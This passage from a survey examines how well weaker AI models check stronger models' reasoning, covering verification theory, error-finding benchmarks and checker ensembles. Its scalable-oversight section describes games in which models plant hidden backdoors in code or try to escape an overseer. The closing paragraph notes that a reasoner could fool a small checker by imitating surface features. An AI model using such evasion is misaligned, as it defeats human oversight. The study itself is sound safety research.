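*Verify to Amplify*, by Kiriaki Fragkia and four of the same researchers, drops the assumption that traces come from a fixed source. An opponent may choose each new trace after seeing the checker's earlier verdicts. After every verdict, an expert reveals the first false step and the checker updates. The checker makes a soundness mistake if it notices the error too late or not at all, and a completeness mistake if it objects too early. It may make at most k soundness mistakes, and the aim is to keep the total number of mistakes low.

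In the example with the secret group, a checker that is not allowed any soundness mistakes can make as many as 999,999 completeness mistakes, because it has to reject each group until the expert clears it. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the expert points to a false trace. That trace reveals the secret group, so the checker makes only one mistake.

For any set of candidates, the total is at most the largest m that satisfies

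C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For a million candidates this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

With a large enough allowance, the checker can follow the majority of the remaining candidates, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. These totals apply however many traces the checker sees. They do not contradict the pessimistic bound, because they do not require perfect soundness.

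The paper then uses such a checker to improve a weak reasoner. It assumes that, on most problems, the reasoner's next step is correct with probability at least α whenever all its earlier steps are correct. This means correct steps can never lead to a dead end, so a correct step must be useful as well as valid. Several reasoners with different skills can also meet the condition together if, at every step, at least one of them has probability at least α of being correct.

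If α is one half, the reasoner may complete a 20-step solution correctly only about once in a million attempts. But if a perfect checker tests every step and the reasoner can try each step up to 20 times, the reasoner fails on fewer than one problem in 50,000.

With an imperfect checker, the result depends heavily on soundness. Suppose the checker accepts all correct steps and 1% of false ones. If half of the proposed steps are correct, only about 1% of the accepted steps are false. If just 1% are correct, about half of the steps the same checker accepts are false. Wrongly rejecting a correct step usually does less harm, since the reasoner can try again.

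### When the reasoner reacts to the checker

A reasoner told that its seventh step failed will rewrite that step and try again. Balcan and colleagues point out that, because of the checker's feedback, the new trace no longer comes from the source that supplied the training examples. The guarantee based on 1,842 examples doesn't cover such traces, especially if the reasoner keeps trying until one passes. The stricter guarantee does, because it applies to every possible trace, but the problems must still come from the same source as before.

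How the developer collects the training data also matters. A developer could record how the reasoner interacts with an expert and train the checker on those records. *Verify to Amplify* describes a case where a checker trained this way rejects a correct step that the expert would have accepted. The reasoner then writes something it almost never wrote for the expert, which contains an error the checker has hardly ever seen. For the same number of examples, the rate of soundness errors can be many times higher than if the checker had trained on the traces its own verdicts provoked. This factor grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate checkers are.

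Training the reasoner to pass the checker changes the traces even more. The limits on the total number of mistakes still hold, because they cover any sequence of traces. But the results about improving a reasoner assume that its weights stay fixed, though it may react to feedback while solving a problem.

All of these guarantees also require someone who knows the correct labels. In *Verify to Amplify*, a small set of known correct traces can replace the expert if it includes every correct solution to the problem. This works for exercises with few solutions, but for a proof that no human expert can follow, there may be nobody who can identify the first false step.

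## How well do weaker models check stronger ones in experiments?

According to the theory, a weak checker should do well when a trace's steps are small and explicit, and badly when the trace omits long computations. Writing its own reasoning should help the checker most when the omitted computations are serial. Most experiments vary the models but not the traces, so they test these predictions only indirectly. They do show how often checkers fail, and many failures have little to do with the number of layers or tokens.

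### Finding the first false step

*ProcessBench* (2024) is an early benchmark for finding errors. A model reads a mathematics problem with a step-by-step solution and must name the earliest false step or report that there is none. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and the best open model at the time, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o.

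Good scores on these problems didn't carry over to harder ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected for *Hard2Verify*. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. (These scores are the harmonic mean of the two rates that balanced accuracy averages, so a checker that accepts everything gets 0 instead of 50.)

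The results also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In one version of the test, the models named the first false step directly. In the other, they labelled every step, and the researchers took the first one labelled false as the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, which can fall below 50% because naming the wrong step counts as a miss.

| Checker | Names the first false step | Labels every step |
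|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 46.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 43.0% |

Labelling every step cut the gap between the two gpt-oss models from 18 points to 3. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely. This fits the theory, since labelling splits one large task into many small checks. But Qwen3-8B, another weak model, became more lopsided when it labelled every step, and its harmonic mean fell from 34 to 29.

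The annotators for *Hard2Verify* also marked a step as false if it relied on an earlier mistake. To label every step, a checker therefore has to trace each step's dependencies back through the proof. In the worst case, this is as hard as deciding whether a path leads from one node to another in a directed graph. A checker that only has to find the first false step doesn't need to trace these dependencies.

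More recent models still miss many errors in harder mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. The models being tested had to judge each proof and explain their verdict. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the explanation also agreed with the experts.

| Checker | Undergraduate problems it can prove | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
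|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved more than twice as many problems as the 35-billion-parameter model but was no better at rejecting flawed proofs. The two models seem to share a low standard for what counts as a proof, since a lack of mathematical ability can't explain this result.

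Training can raise that standard without making the model larger. Kong and colleagues trained the 35B model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, it rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5, a far better prover, rejected 80.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones. The sample is small, and the trained model may have seen other proofs of the same problems during training. Still, a network of this size could evidently express a much better checker than its original training had produced.

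### Small steps and missing steps

A missing step is harder to notice than a false one. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took solutions to grade-school word problems and either deleted a required step or inserted an invented fact. Four judge models with 2 to 26 billion parameters then assessed whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

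These numbers don't show that the judges were unsound. A reader can easily infer a missing step in a grade-school problem, and the answer may well follow without it, as Madiraju points out. Such gaps are far smaller than the ones that, according to the theory, a model can't fill in a single pass. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-3B, hardly judged at all, since it replied "valid" to 148 of 150 solutions in one comparison.

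Gaps matter more in olympiad proofs. Pandit and colleagues describe one proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a claim into cases but treated only one, and another in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for a single input. The checker, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, passed both. Local checks of the written lines can miss such errors because they lie in what the proof leaves out. A sound checker has to test separately that the cases cover everything.

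In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. Before its extra training, the 35B model rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112. About 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, or structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. But these may be the most common errors in the collection, so the figure doesn't prove that gaps are especially hard to catch.

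Checking line by line can make models reject correct reasoning. Naik and colleagues compared three prompts, the strictest of which asks for a step-by-step evaluation. With that prompt, most models accepted close to zero flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking this way may miss how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. *StepGap* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small sample of factual questions. To answer "who died later?", a trace must combine two earlier steps, and a checker that compared the conclusion only with its own direct evidence raised false alarms. In the theory's terms, the checker used too few earlier steps.

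A checker that tends to fill gaps silently can be prompted to report them. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. An AI agent wrote this prompt and 11 others to make gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the best prompt, the model found 108 of them, and it found nearly every error with at least one of the 12. Because the agent refined the prompts on these proofs, the result shows that the model can find such errors when given the right prompt, but not how often it would do so on new proofs.

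*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the theory because it compares tasks with different kinds of checks. In one task, models had to find reading frames, stretches of genetic code that a cell could translate into protein. They almost never produced a valid one, but several models could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. In a task on resistor networks, models made systematic checking errors even after reasoning at length, because they failed to reconstruct the solution. The theory predicts this contrast, though the tasks also differ in subject matter.

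A cleaner experiment would take one set of traces, remove more and more intermediate steps, and measure when checkers of different depths start to fail. None of the studies described here does this. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varies granularity, but there the term means how often a search program calls the checker, not how much work each written step leaves out.

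### Does writing help the checker?

Pandit and colleagues let three models reason at low, medium and high effort before labelling the steps in *Hard2Verify*. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B's harmonic mean rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5's rose by about 12% in relative terms. They also ran gpt-oss-20B at low effort up to 16 times on the same proof and took a majority vote on each step, but this brought no meaningful gain.

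They suggest that checking steps is inherently sequential, but a circuit can test all the steps of an explicit trace at once. The explanation could still be right for these proofs if judging a single step takes several dependent steps of reasoning. Longer reasoning might also help because the model considers more possible objections. This experiment used only olympiad proofs, so it can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing how much longer reasoning helps on serial tasks, such as tracking shuffles of five cups, and on non-serial tasks, such as addition modulo 60.

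Voting's failure also has a simpler explanation, which is that the runs that notice a flaw can be outvoted. If each of eight runs independently has a 1/4 chance of noticing a certain flaw, a majority will reject the proof only about 3% of the time, but at least one run will object 90% of the time. Kong and colleagues' rule rejects a proof if any of the eight runs objects. This raised their trained model's rejection rate for flawed proofs from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81% to 79%. If the runs were independent, the rule would have rejected almost all flawed proofs and accepted only 19% of valid ones, so the runs mostly make the same mistakes.

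Sometimes the written reasoning may not determine the verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) examined the mistakes that Qwen3-8B made on *ProcessBench* and suggested that the model leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes its paragraph about it. Changing the hidden vector at the preceding paragraph break made the model stricter or more lenient, and corrected some of its mistakes. If a model has already settled on a verdict, it doesn't use the additional serial steps that extra tokens give it.

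### Longer traces

Solutions in *Hard2Verify* average about nine steps, but raw traces are much longer. The traces that *Reasoning Jury* (2026) collected from three open models on the 2026 AIME averaged about 154 steps and 13,000 tokens. When the models failed to monitor their own work, they most often kept reasoning at length from a false premise, which almost always made the solution fail.

Models check longer traces less accurately, even though in theory a longer trace needs no deeper checker if local checks are enough. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge the steps of AI agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the runs, accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22.

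Compounding errors account for some of the difference. To find the first error, a checker must judge every step up to it correctly. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering held up fairly well on long runs, while the version that answered at once got much worse. This one result suggests that serial reasoning also matters, but doesn't establish it, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

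Agents are also poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 6,967 mistakes and found that agents recovered after their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never detected the error and carried on.

### Which answers are easier to check than to find?

Many experiments measure checking by its effect on a solver. If a program draws answers from the solver until the checker accepts one, the accuracy of the final answer approaches the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define

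verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the solver.

For example, suppose a solver is right half the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so its precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points over the solver's accuracy.

The idea goes back to *Mind the Gap* (2024), in which Song and colleagues measured how much models improved by checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues report that models in that study could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. Their own newer study of 37 models on nine tasks found a similar division. Gains were largest on Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics, and smaller on questions about facts, common sense and science.

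Complexity theory predicts this for Sudoku and logical formulas. Factual questions are different because they may require no computation. If a checker hasn't learned who won a battle, more layers or a longer trace won't supply the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and still found that they could check answers better than generate them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

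Matrix multiplication also brought small gains. There is a shortcut for checking a product, although Lu and colleagues explain the small gains by saying there is none. To test whether AB = C, one can multiply both sides by a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about n² steps for n × n matrices. If AB ≠ C, the test misses the error only when r happens to make the two results equal. The models apparently didn't use this method, so the small gain here reflects how they checked rather than a limit of the task.

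### What happens as the reasoner gets stronger?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers, including answers to 2,347 mathematics problems. Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers measured these rates on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, to keep the comparison fair.

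Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it. Local checks would catch such a mistake, as in the cup-shuffling trace, so a checker that misses it either skips some of those checks or can't test a step that large.

When the solutions came from strong models, using GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-7B as the checker made little difference, and neither improved final accuracy by more than about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers instead of verifying the reasoning they were given. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake.

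Skill at solving problems seems to help models reject bad solutions. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems and found a rank correlation of 0.78 between how well the models wrote proofs and how well they rejected flawed ones. The correlation between writing proofs and accepting valid ones was −0.49, so stronger provers also tended to reject more valid proofs.

A checker that is much weaker than the model it checks can favor the less accurate answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has a verifier challenge a prover's answers and uses the exchange to select the ones that deserve more trust. When Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the selected answers were right 15.2% of the time and the others 22.3%. Haiku could raise objections only where it had relevant knowledge, and it accepted whatever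 it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the two roles, the selected answers were 27.9 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Haiku's failure came from missing knowledge, which expressivity theory doesn't cover.

### Oversight as a game

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge debates between stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) built on that setup in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the models. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

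One study rated models separately as overseers and as opponents in four games, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability. The estimates include intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, wherever they improve the odds.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
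| Mafia | Find the secret traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing. Its one encouraging feature was that, on the main set of questions, stronger models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters.

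None of these games involves checking a reasoning trace. In the code game, for instance, the overseer sees the attacker's program but not its reasoning, so it has to search for an input on which the program misbehaves. The theory of local checks gives no guarantee in that case. The game's results also differed from those of Zhou and colleagues' study. Stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but a strong model's working backdoor was no more likely to escape notice than a weak model's.

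### Checkers that share the reasoner's mistakes

A weak checker may also accept an error because it would have made the same one. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking others in the same family, and most from checking models of other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Training for reasoning increased the benefit of checking models of other families but reduced the benefit of self-checking. One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

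Models also tend to accept the text they are given. In one of Madiraju's tests, a small Gemma model had to finish a solution in which researchers had either deleted a late intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. It reached the right answer 97.9% of the time when the value was missing, but only 34.5% of the time when it was wrong. The model could clearly calculate the value itself, but it didn't check the one it was given. Judges have other biases that don't depend on the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing.

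Combining checkers that make different mistakes can help a great deal. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If ten such checkers err independently and all accept, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, while ten copies of the same checker still multiply them by only 1.5 because they all make the same mistakes.

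Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, developed a method called Weaver that weights checkers in this way. It needs to know how reliable each one is, and estimates this almost without labelled answers. If a share π of all answers is right, and checker i accepts a share aᵢ of the right answers and bᵢ of the wrong ones, then two independent checkers both accept with probability

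π · a₁ · a₂ + (1 − π) · b₁ · b₂.

The method counts how often each pair of checkers agrees. With 33 checkers, this gives 528 counts and only 66 unknown rates, so the method looks for the rates that best fit all the counts. It estimates π from a few labelled questions.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks, and the checkers had to pick one.

| Method | Average accuracy |
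|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver with 33 checkers | 87.7% |
| Always pick a right answer if there is one | 91.9% |

These checkers were weak in the sense of being unreliable, but some were as large as the model they checked. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no checker had more than 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. Adding more checkers brought smaller gains, because the checkers tended to get the same hard questions wrong.

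Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It scores a question and answer in a single pass, with no reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy, so a very small one-pass checker can be useful for checking a model 175 times its size. But it may be recognising features that usually accompany right answers instead of testing the steps, and a reasoner that learned to imitate those features could fool it.
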